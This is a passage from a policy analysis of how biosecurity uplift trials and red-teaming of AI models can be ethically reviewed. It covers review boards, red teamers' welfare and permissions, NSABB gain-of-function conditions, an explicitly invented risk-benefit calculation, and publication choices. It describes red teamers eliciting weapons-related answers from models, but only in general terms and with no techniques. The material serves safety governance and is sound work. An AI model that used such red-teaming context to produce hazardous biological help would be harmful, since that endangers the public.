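Reviewers would also have to decide whether the experiment had the "potential" to make something dangerous. Under the policy's definition, it does if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", so an outcome that is possible but highly unlikely does not count. This standard is hard to apply to a test of an AI model, because the evaluators want to make the design to find out whether it works. Reviewers might therefore send the experiment to the national body only if they already trusted the model.

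RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. Such criteria would make decisions more consistent, but for AI-generated designs they should also specify how reviewers treat uncertainty about the model. It would be safer to assume a design works unless there is good evidence that it does not.

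Privately funded research remains the largest gap. The 2025 order also called for a strategy on dangerous research without federal funding, due by 1 November 2025. That deadline passed too, and Jones Day (2026), a law firm, reports that a working group has yet to explore how to manage the risks. According to the policy, stopping such research nationwide would need new legislation. AI companies pay for many of their own tests, so this is the gap that matters most for them.

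### Red teamers as workers

No IRB protects red teamers, so they depend on employment law, their contracts and the decency of whoever hires them. They face some of the same burdens as trial participants, often for longer. A red teamer may spend months imagining how to kill large numbers of people, compared with perhaps an afternoon of dangerous questions for a trial participant.

An employer should describe the material to a specialist before she accepts the job, in enough detail for her to decide whether to refuse, because someone who agrees to "safety testing" has not necessarily agreed to act out a biological attack. She should also be able to turn down particular tasks later without losing her position, which is harder for a contractor whose next assignment depends on pleasing the company. Counselling may help, but only if the counsellor is cleared to hear what the work involves or the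 specialist can discuss her distress without giving technical details.

It is also better for the company to pay red teamers for their time, and agree with them beforehand when to stop, than to pay a bonus for each harmful answer. A bonus would encourage them to keep going after they had shown that the model was unsafe, and every further answer adds to the hazardous record.

Confidentiality should protect the red teamer as well as the company. Her logs may contain hundreds of messages in which she pretends to be a terrorist, and without an explanation they could look like evidence of a crime. The company should label the logs as authorised work, restrict access to them and store her name separately where it can. She should be able to choose whether the published results name her. Specialists deserve credit for their work, but a list of people who know how to get dangerous answers from a model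 could attract people with bad intentions.

Like a trial participant, she should remain free to report a reckless test. U.S. trade-secret law protects workers and contractors who confidentially tell a lawyer or government official about a suspected violation of the law. But it may not protect her if she reports a dangerous test that is legal, and many of the tests described here would be legal. The contract should therefore name an outside person or agency to whom she can report serious dangers, even if the company has done nothing illegal.

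Red teamers also need written permission for their tests. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid requests for help with weapons, so an outside researcher who tests a public model without permission could lose her account or receive a legal threat. Developers can promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith, follow agreed rules and privately report what they find. The promise should not cover attempts to acquire materials or distribute dangerous answers, or it would protect attackers who claimed to be testers.

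A company cannot promise a red teamer that the authorities will not prosecute her, and an agreement to pay her legal costs would not keep her out of prison. The company should take legal advice before testing begins and keep unlawful acts out of her assignment. Export controls need particular attention if the team works across borders, because sending controlled technical information to a colleague abroad may require a licence even when both work for the same company.

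## Seeking review when no rule requires it

A company that pays for its own uplift trial can ask an ethics board to review it even if the law does not require this. People who have run such trials recommend doing so, but little has been published on how many evaluators do. The main doubts are whether a board can decide in time, understands biosecurity, and is independent of the company that pays it, and whether readers will misunderstand its approval.

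### What is known about current practice

*STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on interviews with several people who had run uplift trials. It advises evaluators to submit their plans to an IRB and to consult an expert advisory board while planning and running the trial. It describes this as especially important for laboratory work, where participants are more likely to be hurt. STREAM does not report how many of the interviewees had used either kind of board, so it shows what experienced people recommend but not how often they do it themselves. Its advice on reporting uplift trials doesn't include stating whether a board approved the work.

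STREAM also warns that a company's own employees may not represent attackers well. Recruiting elsewhere would therefore give organisers a more relevant sample and avoid pressure on their staff.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports interviews that RAND carried out in July and August 2025. The researchers approached 53 people and interviewed 16, who together discussed 16 trials of language models. Six trials were mainly about biology, and seven examined how much a model could help an attacker in the worst case. The paper describes ten kinds of methodological problem, such as unrealistic tasks and models that change during a trial. Ethics review is not among them, and the main text doesn't report whether any of the 16 trials had it.

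This omission is hard to interpret. The interviews were about methods, so an interviewee whose trial had easily passed board review would have had little reason to mention it. RAND's own IRB considered the interview project and found it exempt. The record of review is therefore clearer for these interviews with consenting experts than for RAND's earlier trial of attack planning.

Many more studies collect human baselines, the human scores that evaluators compare with a model's. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 such studies. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to compare people and models reliably. The abstract gives no figure for ethics approval. If documentation is generally poor, a paper that doesn't mention an ethics board is weak evidence that no board reviewed the study.

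The best evidence on whether ethics review discourages research with people comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents rated how much various obstacles had affected their ability to do such research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Difficulty complying with ethics requirements averaged 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time, 2.3 for lack of funding and 1.8 for lack of participants.

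Technical researchers rated ethics compliance 1.6, while researchers in fields that study people more often, such as psychology and social science, rated it 0.67. One plausible explanation is that the process seems hardest to people who have rarely been through it. If so, the process may be a bigger obstacle for engineers at AI companies than the overall average suggests.

The survey was not specifically about biology, and about 70% of respondents worked or studied at universities, which usually have review boards. Only seven worked in industry. In the interviews, three people from industry and non-profits said their sectors often lack any formal system of ethics review. One of them, a policy manager, deals with this by funding student fellowships at universities. An academic interviewee complained that waiting for approval could interrupt a project.

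A private evaluator may have more trouble finding a review board than meeting its requirements. Hiring a commercial board, as Active Site did, solves the problem of finding one but makes the board's independence more doubtful.

### Review as a source of legitimacy

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos researchers acknowledge that research without federal funding may not need formal review, but they still consider seeking it "an important step in establishing the legitimacy" of research on how people use AI. They do not define legitimacy or develop the argument further. Their own study would normally have needed approval, so the advice matters mainly to private companies.

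The argument is strongest if legitimacy means treating participants properly. In a privately funded trial, there may be nobody whose job is to protect them, while the organisers want to recruit quickly and keep people until the end. A board can insist on changes before anyone takes a risk, and it can give participants someone outside the research team to complain to. Participants benefit from this even if the public never hears about the review.

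Approval is much weaker evidence that a trial's results are sound. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", their term for including human participants superficially so that research looks valid. A company could misuse ethics approval in a similar way, for instance to make a trial look credible when it is too small to detect the danger it was meant to measure.

Copying medicine's reporting standards, which STREAM suggests as a model, would also not give evaluators the same benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the versions of these standards for medical AI assume well-established regulatory oversight. A privately funded uplift trial may have no such oversight unless its organisers arrange it.

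### Time before a release

AI developers work to tight commercial schedules. A review board that meets once a month could delay a release or, perhaps more likely, lead the company to skip the trial. The company would then release the model without knowing how much it helps people create biological threats.

The time a review takes matters more for a written trial that a company wants to finish in two weeks, using a model less than a month old, than for a laboratory trial. Laboratory trials take months to plan, so the board can work while the organisers prepare.

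A standing protocol, which a board approves in advance, would save most of that time. It would settle everything that does not depend on the particular model:

- who may take part, and how the organisers recruit, screen and pay them
- what kinds of question participants may see, and for how long
- what the consent form tells them
- when staff must stop a session.

Once a new model was ready, the board would need to consider only what had changed. Similarly, for research the Common Rule covers, one experienced board member can approve minor changes to an approved study. Active Site's amendments showed that a study can change under review without starting again.

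Deciding which changes are minor is difficult. A new model might qualify if it has the same safeguards and is used for the same questions. A version without safeguards should not qualify, and neither should a model that has scored far higher than earlier ones on biology benchmarks, because participants might learn more from it than the board had assumed.

Models can also change without a new name. One RAND interviewee, who was working on a cybersecurity trial, said a model had started refusing many more requests after an update. That update probably made the model safer, but another could do the opposite. A standing protocol should therefore require the organisers to use a fixed version or report every update to the board. It should also expire, perhaps after a year, so that the board has to reconsider its assumptions.

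Time pressure is also a reason to seek review. STREAM warns that evaluators in a hurry are more likely to make errors and misjudgements. A protocol written months earlier would stop them from improvising the rules on screening and consent in the week before a release.

### Boards without biosecurity expertise

A typical IRB may have no member who can tell whether a question about a virus is textbook material or something more dangerous. It might approve a hazardous trial without noticing the hazard, or reject a harmless one because the application mentions bioweapons.

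An institution can address this by making a biosecurity specialist a full member of the board who, unlike an invited expert, can vote. This makes most sense for a board that regularly reviews such trials.

Organisers could also use a separate advisory board, which one of RAND's interviewees recommended for studies that involve security or commercial secrets. For a trial about bioterrorism, they might consult national-security advisers, who could independently assess the information hazards. Paskov and colleagues present this mainly as a way to decide what to disclose about a study. STREAM advises consulting the experts during planning, which is better for safety because the task can still be changed then.

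Many trials already have experts on the research team, including 12 of the 16 covered in RAND's interviews. An outside board can add experts with no stake in whether the trial goes ahead. Such people may be hard to find. When RAND's researchers asked interviewees to suggest others, they often heard names already on their list, and one interviewee called the uplift world "still kind of small". A specialist who advises on one trial may be running another funded by the same company. Organisers could look for reviewers in hospital biosafety or public health, where people understand the biology and are less likely to depend on AI companies for work.

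Adding experts achieves little if the board then leaves misuse out of its decision, which the Common Rule's clause on long-range effects may encourage. That clause does not bind a company whose trial falls outside the rule, so the company can ask the board in writing to consider misuse as well as the risks to participants. A voluntary review can therefore be broader than a compulsory one, although a commercial board may apply its usual criteria unless the client asks for more.

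### Boards chosen by the client

A company that seeks review voluntarily can choose the reviewer. It might pick a lenient board, or withdraw its application when one board objects and try another. A commercial board may also want the client to come back. The Common Rule bars individual members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but the board itself still has an interest in its fees.

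Outsiders would struggle to detect any of this. Three of the 16 trials that RAND's interviewees discussed will probably never be published, because of commercial or security concerns. Only one person from industry agreed to an interview, despite several attempts to recruit more.

An in-house board has the same problem. Los Alamos's own board reviewed a study that the laboratory's researchers ran on its employees. A university board may be more neutral, but a university that relies on an AI company for grants or access to models also has a reason to accommodate the company.

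A company can make the choice of board more credible by paying the fee in advance, whatever the decision, and letting a government institute or an independent funder choose the board. It should also tell the board whether another board has already considered the protocol and, if so, what that board decided. Otherwise, the company could keep applying to different boards until it got the answer it wanted.

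An outside team running the trial could put these terms in its contract with the developer. Paskov and colleagues make a similar point about the right to publish, and note that the terms researchers can get depend on their power. A team that needs access to an unreleased model may not be able to insist on these terms.

Even a board chosen by the company that hires it is better for participants than no board, as long as it is willing to refuse approval. But outsiders should give its approval little weight unless they know how the company chose it.

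### What readers take approval to mean

Approval can mislead people even if the board is independent and does its job well. When Los Alamos National Laboratory publicised its pilot, it stated in a short note labelled "Ethics" that the human-subjects board had approved the study and that participants had consented. The note was accurate, and the pilot used harmless materials. But if a company published the same note about a trial in which people planned attacks with an unrestricted model, many readers would assume that someone had also assessed the danger to the public.

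A company should seek approval even if the public may take false comfort from it, because review protects participants and the company can easily correct the misunderstanding. It should state that the board considered risks to participants, then name whoever assessed the risk of misuse or admit that nobody did. Few companies would want to publish that admission, so the practice would give them a reason to have the risk of misuse reviewed too.

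On balance, evaluators should seek full review for every laboratory trial, and for any written trial that is too long or too hazardous to qualify for the exemption for benign interventions. If a written trial seems to qualify, it should be enough for an IRB office to confirm that it does.

### When researchers judge their own case

Conferences can encourage researchers to seek review by asking about it. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question on whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether an IRB or an equivalent body approved the study. In the accompanying guidelines, NeurIPS notes that some countries may require approval and tells authors to state clearly if they obtained it.

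*From Benchmark to Bench* (Llompart, Guner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs drugs, includes the researchers' answers to this checklist. The study did not test biological threats, but four chemists answered 28 questions about molecules and the AI's reasoning. They could not reliably tell the AI's molecules from real compounds. The researchers accept in their checklist answers that this part of the study involved human subjects. They answer "No" to the question about approval, explaining that the exercise "carries no risk".

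They are probably almost right. Still, the chemists participated as part of their normal work, so a board might have asked whether they felt free to decline. The paper also shows some results separately for each chemist, without names, but with only four participants, a colleague might be able to guess whose results were whose.

A board would probably have approved this study quickly or found it exempt. The weakness is that the people who wanted to run the study also decided it was safe. Evaluators could give much the same answer about experts who grade plans for a biological attack, since those experts would also only be rating written material. NeurIPS could make the question more useful by asking who decided approval was unnecessary.

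The checklist covers misuse separately, in two questions about whether authors have discussed harmful uses of their work and whether they have described safeguards for releasing risky models or data. Neither question is about whether anyone else has assessed the danger. Llompart and colleagues answer yes to both, based on their own assessment.

Authors complete the checklist after the research is done, when it is too late for a review board to protect anyone. The checklist may still influence researchers who know beforehand that they will have to complete it. But AI companies usually publish their biological tests in their own model reports, so they don't have to answer a conference's questions about ethics approval.

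## Weighing harm against benefit without a review board

When no review board weighs a test's danger to the public, someone else has to judge whether the test is worth the risk. Evaluators can borrow principles from medicine, computer security and virology, and can roughly quantify the harms and benefits. These estimates are more useful for choosing between two designs than for showing that a test should go ahead. Who makes the judgment also matters, because the people who know most about a test are usually the ones who want to run it.

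### Principles to borrow

HHS's *The Belmont Report*, written by a national commission, is based on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting anyone who cannot. Beneficence means doing no harm, while maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice is about who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it. The report's examples of injustice include the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis.

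Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond IRBs* (2017) points out that the commission had in mind controlled experiments on a limited number of people. But in its report the commission also recognised that research can affect "society at large", and held that society has a duty to recognise the longer-term risks of new knowledge. An evaluator not bound by the Common Rule can take this broader view instead of excluding long-range effects, as the rule does.

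Justice is probably the most useful of the three principles for a test that mainly endangers the public, because the company learns about its product while strangers carry most of the risk. Respect for persons is much harder to apply, since nobody can ask every stranger for consent.

The Belmont Report acknowledges that benefits and risks can rarely be quantified, although people speak of a "favorable ratio" between them. It sensibly advises reviewers to check the assumptions behind a study, separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be, and compare the investigators' estimates with known facts. Reviewers should also ask how likely the benefits are. Evaluators of AI systems can easily forget this and weigh a small chance of misuse against "better safeguards" as if the safeguards were certain to follow.

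Computer-security researchers had to think about risks to outsiders before AI evaluators did. They study malicious software and faults in systems that millions of people use, often without any research participants. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted the Belmont principles to this work and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Under this fourth principle, researchers should find out which laws apply to them, be open about their methods and results, and be accountable for their actions.

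Another of their proposals, which matters more for biological tests, is that researchers ask whether a study could harm people instead of whether it has human subjects. A set of dangerous virology questions has no subjects but could harm a great many people. *The Menlo Report* also counts criminals among the groups that researchers must consider, because criminals read published findings and may exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it. A finding that a freely downloadable AI model helps with weapons is an extreme case, since nobody can recall the copies.

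Dittrich and colleagues would judge a study's risk against the risks people already face. A researcher studying live malware might accidentally infect a stranger's computer, but computers encounter malware every day. This comparison is reassuring for a biology test that uses only textbook material, but not for one that might help someone start an epidemic, because engineered epidemics are not part of daily life.

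The duty to be open is hard to meet fully in biology, where some material has to stay secret. As a rule of thumb, Bit by Bit's *Respect for Law and Public Interest* suggests asking whether you would be comfortable seeing your procedures on the front page of your local newspaper. An evaluator cannot publish hazardous questions, but she should be comfortable with the public knowing that the test took place, who approved it and how the team protected the material.

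Virologists have also argued about experiments that could endanger the public. In October 2014 the U.S. government paused new funding for certain work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to judge such proposals. The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) set out eight conditions for funding. The board voted unanimously that May to finalise the draft with minor edits, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*. The conditions were advisory and applied to work likely to produce a pathogen that spreads easily between people and makes them seriously ill. Few tests of AI systems come close to that, but most of the conditions transfer fairly well.

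| Condition for funding | Equivalent for a test of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Peer reviewers judge the research valuable | Someone outside the team agrees that the question matters |
| The pathogen could arise in nature | No close equivalent, though evaluators can ask whether attackers could already do the same with existing tools |
| The benefits to society justify the risks | The same, leaving out the company's own gains |
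| No safer method would work equally well | The team has considered existing data and proxy tasks |
| The researchers and institution can work safely and respond to accidents | The team can protect its questions, transcripts and models as well as any laboratory |
| The researchers expect to share the results broadly | The team can share its conclusions, if not the hazardous material |
| The funding arrangements allow continuing oversight | Someone outside the team can stop the test after it has started |
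| The research is ethically justifiable | The same |

A project had to meet all eight conditions. That is stricter than adding up harms and benefits, because a large benefit cannot make up for poor security or for ignoring a safer method. Evaluators would do well to keep the requirement that every condition be met, even if they change the conditions.

### Six questions in order

These principles suggest six questions for anyone planning a test. The questions that can end a project before the team has created anything hazardous come first.

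1. Which decision could the result change?
2. Is the answer already known?
3. Would a safer design answer the question?
4. What would remain hazardous afterwards?
5. Who bears that risk?
6. Who outside the team has agreed?

If nobody will act on the result, the test has risks and no benefit. Before testing, the team should write down who will make the decision and which result would change it. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) argues for testing before deployment, so that developers still have time to add protections. If a company has already committed to its strictest safeguards, another alarming score may not change what it does. BlueDot likewise advises people who build biosecurity tools to check first that the intended users want them.

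The chance of an unforeseen benefit is a poor reason to write a set of hazardous questions, because the hazard exists as soon as the questions are written and the benefit may never come. Evaluators might object that research often turns out to be useful in ways nobody predicted. That is a good reason to fund research without a clear purpose when the research is harmless.

The answer to an evaluator's question may already be available from the literature or from tests at other companies. Pannu and colleagues describe a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, out of its training data. Within a few weeks, other scientists trained the model on such viruses. An evaluator who only wants to know whether leaving out data is a reliable safeguard already has a clear counterexample and doesn't need to produce another with more dangerous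 data.

However, earlier test results can become outdated. Pannu and colleagues rightly warned against using two early written trials, which found no significant benefit from AI, to predict what later models could do. A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous may be out of date within a year, though a finding that it can usually holds for its successors.

The NSABB Working Group's wording on safer designs is a little too generous to researchers. It requires them to use a less risky method only if one is "equally efficacious", and a proxy task is rarely as informative as the real task, so a team could reject almost any proxy on those grounds. It is better to ask whether the safer design is good enough for the decision the team has already named. If the company would strengthen its safeguards after a worrying result on a proxy task, a more realistic test would add risk without changing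 what the company does.

Next, the team should list what will still exist after the test, such as questions, transcripts, modified models, biological designs and what people have learned. Each item that can be deleted needs a deletion date and a person responsible for it. The NSABB Working Group suggests deciding in advance which experimental outcomes would make researchers stop and reconsider the risks. In a test of an AI system, one such outcome might be a model doing far better than expected. The team could then stop after a few successes instead of collecting fifty.

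*The Menlo Report* recommends preparing for unlikely but severe accidents, for example by keeping a list of people to notify. For a leak of hazardous biological material, the list might include the model's developer, a government contact and the companies that sell synthetic DNA, which could then watch for suspicious orders.

The risk falls unevenly. The Working Group noted that if research could cause a pandemic, fairness has to be judged worldwide. A country with few hospitals and no vaccine factories would suffer more from an epidemic than the country where the company is based. That does not necessarily make the test unfair, because people everywhere gain if a dangerous model gets better safeguards. But the evaluator should not count the company's commercial gains as a benefit, since the people at risk don't share them.

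Finally, someone outside the team should agree to the test. That person should see the design before agreeing, be free to say no, and gain nothing if the test goes ahead. The Working Group suggested representative decision-making and publicly accountable governance in place of individual consent from the public. For a test of an AI system, a government institute or public health agency probably comes closest to representing the public. Local officials also have a claim to be involved if the test includes laboratory work. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), a member of a community committee on containment laboratories in Frederick, Maryland, asked at the board's May 2016 meeting for state and local health officials to take part in reviews.

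### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. They do not describe any real model, test or pathogen.

A company is about to release a chatbot with ordinary safeguards, but will add stronger ones if a test shows that the chatbot gives too much help with biological weapons. The expected benefit of the test is the chance that the result changes the company's decision, times the harm that the change would avoid. The expected harm is the chance that hazardous material leaks, times the chance that someone then misuses it successfully, times the resulting loss.

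Suppose successful misuse would kill a million people, and the stronger safeguards would lower the chance of such an attack by 1 in 10,000. The safeguards would then save 100 lives on average (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000).

The company can choose between a proxy test and a realistic one. The realistic test is more convincing, so it has a 10% chance of changing the decision, compared with 8% for the proxy. Material from either test has a 2% chance of leaking. The realistic material would be much more useful to an attacker, so the chance of successful misuse after a leak is 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the proxy material.

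- **Proxy test:** the benefit is 0.08 × 100 = 8 lives. The harm is 0.02 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 2 lives. The test saves 6 lives on average.
- **Realistic test:** the benefit is 0.10 × 100 = 10 lives. The harm is 0.02 × 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 40 lives. The test costs 30 lives on average.

All of these inputs are guesses, so it is worth seeing what happens when they are wrong by a factor of ten.

| Invented assumptions | Proxy test (lives saved on average) | Realistic test (lives saved on average) |
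|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | +6 | −30 |
| Stronger safeguards prevent ten times as much harm | +78 | +60 |
| Stronger safeguards prevent a tenth as much harm | −1.2 | −39 |
| Misuse after a leak is a tenth as likely | +7.8 | +6 |
| Misuse after a leak is ten times as likely | −12 | −390 |

The proxy test does better than the realistic test in every row, but whether either is worth running depends on the row. The realistic test's expected benefit equals its expected harm if the chance of misuse after a leak is 1 in 2,000, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish 1 in 500 from 1 in 5,000. A team that used this calculation to justify the realistic test would be relying on its own choice of that probability.

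Comparing two test designs is more reliable than estimating the harm and benefit of each separately, because the designs share many unknowns and an error in a shared number often shifts both results in the same direction. Some comparisons need no numbers. If the team can make a leak less likely without changing anything else about a test, the safer version is better, leaving aside any added cost or delay.

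The size of the imagined catastrophe has little effect on whether a test's benefits outweigh its harms. If the attack would kill ten million people instead of one million, the safeguards would save ten times as many lives and a leak would kill ten times as many people. Every figure in the table grows tenfold and no verdict changes. Evaluators should therefore spend their time estimating the probabilities.

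Rankings can still be wrong if the guesses behind them are wrong. Suppose the company's managers distrust proxy tests, so the proxy has only a 1% chance of changing their minds, and misuse is a tenth as likely as first assumed. The proxy test then saves 0.8 lives and the realistic test saves 6. If instead the starting figures hold, except that better security cuts the chance of a leak from 2% to 0.1%, the realistic test saves 8 lives and the proxy saves 7.9. A near tie like this should go to the proxy, because its expected harm is 20 times smaller and a mistake in the guesses would do less damage.

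The sum also omits laboratory accidents, harm to participants and the benefits lost by restricting a useful product. It treats any change of decision as an improvement, although a test may falsely reassure a company. If the proxy test had a 6% chance of leading the company to drop safeguards that would have saved 100 lives, that risk alone would cancel the test's net benefit.

### When the probabilities are guesses

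The government ran into the same difficulty when it tried to weigh the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. It hired Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that later designed questions for OpenAI's trial, to spend eight months assessing them. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the assessment as comparative, measuring how much riskier research on modified viruses was than research on the natural ones. The analysts did not estimate the probability of the benefits, so the NSABB Working Group concluded that nobody could directly compare risk with benefit for a proposed project.

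Eight months of paid analysis could not produce a simple balance of harm against benefit for a few families of virus, so a company should not expect a quick analysis to produce one for a chatbot. Weighing the two is still useful because it shows which guess the answer depends on. The team can then try to improve that guess or reduce the underlying hazard.

The Working Group also looked at ways of deciding that need fewer numbers. One is "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This would normally favour caution, but it gives little help in deciding whether to test an AI system, because the worst outcome either way is a pandemic. Material from the test could help someone cause one, but so could a model that the company releases without running the test.

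Precaution has a similar problem, because caution about the test may be a reason not to run it, while caution about the model may be a reason to run it. A company could avoid the dangers of both the test and the model by applying strong safeguards without testing, but biologists and other legitimate users might then lose a useful tool for no good reason. That may be acceptable if the delay is short or the restriction is narrow.

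Two of the Working Group's other approaches suit evaluators better. A threshold approach requires extra approval for some activities, however favourable the balance of benefit and harm looks. A company might require this approval for any test that removes a capable model's safeguards or produces a complete attack plan. Under planned adaptation, researchers begin with limited work and use what they learn to decide whether to go further. An evaluator could start with harmless questions and write more hazardous ones only if the model answered the first set well and the company still had a decision to make.

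Thresholds have to be clear, or they will stop work that nobody meant to stop. At the NSABB meeting, a Gryphon Scientific employee speaking for himself said that many researchers had abandoned projects because they couldn't tell whether the funding pause applied to them. He wanted the government to name people who could answer that question. A company with its own thresholds should likewise name people who can tell researchers whether those thresholds apply to their work.

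Guesswork is more troubling when the people guessing want to run the test. In the worked example, a team could change the realistic test's expected result from 30 lives lost to 6 saved by lowering its estimate of the chance of misuse from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. The team could do this without being dishonest, because people who have spent months designing a test know its purpose and precautions in detail and may find it hard to picture how it could go wrong.

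Another speaker at the NSABB meeting, Tyler John of NIH's bioethics department, speaking for himself, suggested that researchers might have to get an independent risk assessment and include its cost in the project's budget. This would work well for a hazardous test of an AI system. The outside assessor should estimate the chance of a leak and of later misuse before seeing the team's own figures, because people who see a number first tend to stay close to it. The assessor may still want to please the client, as a commercial review board might. Even so, if the two sets of estimates were far apart, the company would know not to rely on either.

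### A precedent from biodefence

U.S. agencies faced a similar choice in the late 1990s. They wanted to know what an attacker could do with biological weapons, and the most direct way to find out was to try it. In September 2001, the *New York Times* journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described three secret projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs, without live pathogens. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and had made harmless organisms in it. It was also planning to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

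Officials said the projects were defensive and therefore legal under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1975. The treaty allows countries to keep biological agents in types and quantities that have a protective or other peaceful purpose, so the anthrax plan was fairly easy to defend if the quantities stayed small.

The bomblet was harder to defend because a separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no exception for protective work. Critics argued that a copy of a germ bomb is still a germ bomb, though defenders could reply that a copy built for study is not designed for hostile use. Government officials had disagreed about this before the projects became public.

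Critics also complained that the United States had left the projects out of the yearly declarations that members of the treaty exchange to build trust. Even if the purpose was sincerely defensive, other countries saw only the bomb and the secrecy, and they could not easily check the American account because the treaty, as Zhang notes, has no verification mechanism. The United States had rejected a proposal for one in July 2001, less than two months before the newspaper's report.

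The projects also show that whether a proxy is adequate depends on the question. Harmless organisms were enough for the germ factory because the Pentagon wanted to know whether anyone would notice the purchases and construction. A real pathogen would have added danger and almost no information. The anthrax plan, however, was meant to test whether a vaccine worked against one particular strain. Researchers could have studied related strains first, but a harmless substitute could not have answered that question.

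Most tests of AI systems are more likely to create distrust between governments than to conflict with the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty obliges governments to prohibit biological weapons on their territory, so a company that made a real agent or a delivery device could violate national law, but a list of test questions is neither. If a foreign government learned that an AI company and a defence agency had secretly measured how well a model designs pathogens, it might reasonably suspect that they wanted the designs. The company could reduce that suspicion by announcing that such tests take place and publishing its safety rules, without revealing the tests' content.

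### When one group can act alone

Suppose 25 people independently consider the same risky project, and 24 of them decide against it. BlueDot warns that if the last one goes ahead, the damage is done. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen without anyone being reckless. Each person honestly estimates the project's value, some estimates are too optimistic, and the most optimistic person acts.

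When each group decides for itself whether to run a test, the chance that at least one runs a test that is not worth its risk grows with the number of groups. Suppose each group has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that such a test is worth running. If ten groups judge independently, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 25 groups it is about 72%. In practice, groups read the same papers and consult the same experts, so their mistakes overlap and the real figures would be lower.

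A team that is alone in favouring a test should therefore doubt its own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues argue for a "principle of conformity", under which such a team gives weight to what the others think instead of acting only on its own estimate. But a developer that has seen its unreleased model's scores may know something the others don't, although it could share the scores and see whether they change their minds. And if no one else has run a test, that may only mean that no one else had the money or access to the model.

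Before running a dangerous test, a group could describe it in general terms to one trusted body, such as a government institute, which could say whether others had considered something similar and why they decided against it. This would be safer than describing the test to 24 other groups, which would spread the idea. Companies also may not want competitors to know their plans.

In an NSABB discussion of the institutional committees that review dual-use research, Patrick Fitch, of a federal biodefence laboratory, proposed collecting information about the committees' decisions and difficulties, so that they could learn from one another and treat similar experiments consistently. AI evaluators could keep a comparable record of the tests that groups had proposed, run or turned down, without the hazardous details, so that a new team could see whether other groups had already rejected its idea.

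Giving every reviewer a veto would block too many worthwhile tests. If five reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a worthwhile test, and any one of them can stop it, they will block it about 41% of the time. Blocking a test may leave a dangerous model on the market. Most tests are better decided by majority vote, or by one named person who has heard all the objections. A veto makes sense for the few tests whose material could contribute to a pandemic.

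### Reviewing risks to society

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is aimed at risks that IRBs tend to leave out. It began with a grant programme for AI research. Applicants write a statement about how their project could harm society and what they will do to prevent it. A panel of academics from several disciplines discusses the statement with them and may ask for changes. The researchers cannot receive their grant until they complete the process.

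In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who developed the review, published an evaluation of its first year. All the researchers who responded were willing to go through it again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. There were few responses, so the 95% interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%. Dual use was among the problems the panel raised most often.

This is encouraging, but it shows only that researchers found the process tolerable and often useful, not that their projects became safer. People who depend on a grant programme also have some reason to be polite about its rules. And a general academic panel, like a typical IRB, may lack biosecurity expertise.

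The best feature of the Stanford review is that the panel sees a project before the funding arrives, when the design is still easy to change. The review also covers projects with no human subjects, so it could consider a benchmark or a modified model that an IRB would decline to review.

Its main weakness for biological tests is that the researchers write the first account of the risks, so if they overlook a hazard, the panel may too. A biosecurity specialist on the panel would help, as would giving the panel the full test plan and, where necessary, secure access to sample questions.

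An AI company that pays for its own tests could withhold a test's budget, or a version of the model without safeguards, until a panel has finished its review, much as a funder can withhold a grant. The person who controls the budget or the model should not belong to the evaluation team or answer to a manager whose product launch depends on the result.

The amount of review should match the hazard. If a benchmark uses only textbook questions, one outside specialist could read the team's answers to the six questions in an hour. A new set of hazardous questions should go to a panel that includes a biosecurity specialist, along with an independent estimate of the risks. For a test that would create a dangerous biological design, or a capable model trained to produce one, the company should also get agreement from a government body that can refuse. If no government body will take that responsibility,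 the company should choose a safer test.

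## Deciding what to publish

Outsiders cannot check a claim that a model is safe or dangerous without knowing how evaluators tested it. But a full account of the method may help a malicious reader, and sometimes the result alone may too. The rules that evaluators now use mostly agree on publishing the main findings and keeping hazardous test questions private, but they differ on much of the rest.

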